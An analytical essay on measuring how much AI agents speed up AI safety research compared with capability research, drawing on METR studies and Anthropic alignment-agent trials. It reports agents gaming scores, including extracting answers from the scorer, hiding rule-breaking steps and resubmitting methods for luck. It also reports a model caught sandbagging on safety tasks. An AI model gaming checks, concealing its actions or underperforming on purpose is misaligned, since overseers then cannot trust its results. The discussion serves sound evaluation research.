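Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects.

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; performance of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks; share of staged sabotage that overseers catch; tests for misalignment; fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
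| Staff surveys | AI use and gains in productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Work records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work at different levels of oversight; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions that AI systems may take without approval |

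Three of these measures allow a direct comparison of safety and capability research: AI performance on research tasks, comparisons of AI with people and with mixed human-AI teams, and productivity surveys. Companies already publish many results on research tasks, but most of those tasks involve software. Chan and colleagues call for more tasks from safety research, such as interpretability and red-teaming.

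Surveys are easy to run but not very reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The problems included the small sample, the wording of the questions, and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them. A comparison between teams would still work if everyone overestimated AI's help by the same factor, because the errors would cancel. But researchers may misjudge their progress more when they have no score to measure it by.

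The best of the three methods is an experiment that randomly assigns people or teams to work with different AI help. It is also the most expensive, because companies have to recruit skilled researchers and pay them for hours of work.

### The speed-up in capability research

The evidence is fairly strong for capability tasks that have a score. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization tasks. The models did worse on work that required judgment, and Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

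METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to measure how much AI speeds up research, which can't be inferred from an AI matching a person's result. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared a newer model with an older one on a single task, and the speed-up over working without AI could be larger.

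METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a broader estimate, which Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

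The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is capability progress at roughly twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A company could cross this threshold even if its safety research had not sped up at all.

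Results from everyday work are less impressive than benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with internal data from two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how much AI speeds up capability research, and they could do the same for safety research.

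### Trials in safety research

Anthropic has published two trials in which AI agents worked on alignment problems with scored results. The agents did better than the human baselines, but the comparisons were not on equal terms.

In the April trial of weak-to-strong training by Wen and colleagues, the AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Their best method recovered less of the gap on coding, 47%, but this was still double the human baseline, according to Anthropic's account quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

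The August trial by Chen and colleagues covered ten kinds of alignment failure. In the main runs, the agents closed the gap to a perfect score by amounts ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). On average, they outperformed the best human idea after six hours of testing methods. The human researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but unlike the agents, they could not revise it.

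On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%, but this overstates the agents' lead because the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal must therefore have closed around 60% to 70% of the gap, whether the 20% is a relative improvement or a difference in percentage points.

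The agents had a clearer advantage in cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for six hours would cost $120, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea. Because agents are cheap, they can try many ideas that no one would pay a person to test.

In a smaller experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, they closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agents were optimizing for those ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to cover many others. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

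None of these results gives a speed-up for safety research that can be compared with METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up for Anthropic's capability research. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how long people took to reach the same result with and without AI, and what share of safety research such tasks represent.

A shortage of computing power for experiments may slow capability research more than safety research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still considers such a shortage plausible in capability research, although it has not stopped the recent acceleration. Much safety research can use small models. The August trial, for example, used 30 minutes of training on one chip. But if the results have to work on the largest models, safety researchers will eventually need scarce computing power to test them there. One of the top methods from the April trial made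 no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Would more scored safety tasks help?

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks. The name stands for something that the field should build, so there are no scores yet. Narrower benchmarks exist, such as AuditBench for alignment auditing. AI companies also build or buy safety research tasks for internal use, but the post argues that nothing large and widely used exists to match the benchmarks for capability research.

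On this view, safety research may be slow to automate partly because people have not built enough scored tasks for it. Companies use such tasks to train and compare models, so a popular safety benchmark could direct AI effort toward safety and give companies a reason to compete on it. Researchers would also learn which tasks they can delegate to which models.

A benchmark could also help detect *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. A model that sandbags only on safety research will speed it up less, relative to capability research, than the model's skills would allow. A low score on safety tasks alone wouldn't show whether the model was sandbagging or lacked the skill, so testers would also need similar capability tasks for comparison.

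The formula for overall speed-up indicates how much such a benchmark could achieve. If half of safety research consists of scored tasks, automating all of them can at most double its speed, because researchers would still have to do the half that requires judgment. If people found good ways to score half of the remaining work, AI could take over 75% of the total, and the maximum speed-up would rise to fourfold.

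That benefit depends on whether a higher score means lower risk. In the April trial, agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They found that limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

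The August trial had better protection against cheating. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark remained hidden. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model the agents were built on, checked their code before each run. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%) and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid steps that broke the rules.

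A score can also be misleading without any cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that agents often improve the metric for an alignment task while missing the task's intent. Independent reruns tended to converge on the same strategies and failures, so agreement among ten agents may provide little more evidence than one agent's result.

People also still have to decide what to score, and they can't write a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of. Human guidance on methods seems less important. Starting agents from a researcher's specific idea did not improve their results in August, although giving each agent a different broad direction had helped in April.

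Some of the benefit would go to capability research. frmsaul acknowledges that safety discoveries can make models more capable, but expects the effect to be small because so much talent and money already go into capabilities. Training models on safety research tasks could also improve their general research skills. If this training made both kinds of research 20% faster, the relative speed-up would not change.

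I think the field should build more of these tasks, mainly because companies are already automating the equivalent capability work. But higher scores on them would be weak evidence that safety research is catching up, because agents can make the most progress on problems that people already know how to measure.

### A fair comparison

METR's pilot suggests how to measure the relative speed-up properly. Researchers could pair safety tasks with capability tasks that take skilled people about as long without AI and need similar amounts of computing power. For example, one task might be to make a model resist new jailbreaks, and the other to improve its performance on new programming problems. The researchers would randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, use the same models for both tasks, and measure how long each group took to reach the same standard.

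The test should include tasks that require judgment as well as tasks that can be scored, in proportion to the time researchers spend on each. If AI sped up scored tasks equally in both fields, a test with only scored tasks would give a relative speed-up of 1, even if the true figure for all research were 2.5.

The study would also need to be fairly large. Suppose the 95% interval for each speed-up runs from two-thirds to one and a half times the estimate. Dividing one speed-up by the other combines their errors, so the relative speed-up would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. A result of 1.5 would then be consistent with no difference. Halving the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale would take about four times as many participants.

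People outside the company should judge the results without knowing which ones came from teams with AI help. They should also check whether both the safety and the capability methods still work on later models. Suppose a safety team develops 4 methods without AI and 12 with it in the same amount of time, a threefold speed-up in methods developed. If 2 of the 4 and 3 of the 12 still work on the next generation of models, the speed-up in lasting results is only 1.5-fold.

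If researchers wait for the next generation, the answer will describe AI models that are already out of date. For a faster answer, the teams could develop methods on an older model, and the researchers could then test those methods on newer models that already exist. The August trial did something similar with larger models, but a better test would use models from several generations and developers. The participants should not have access to the newer models, and the AI agents should not have learned about them in training.
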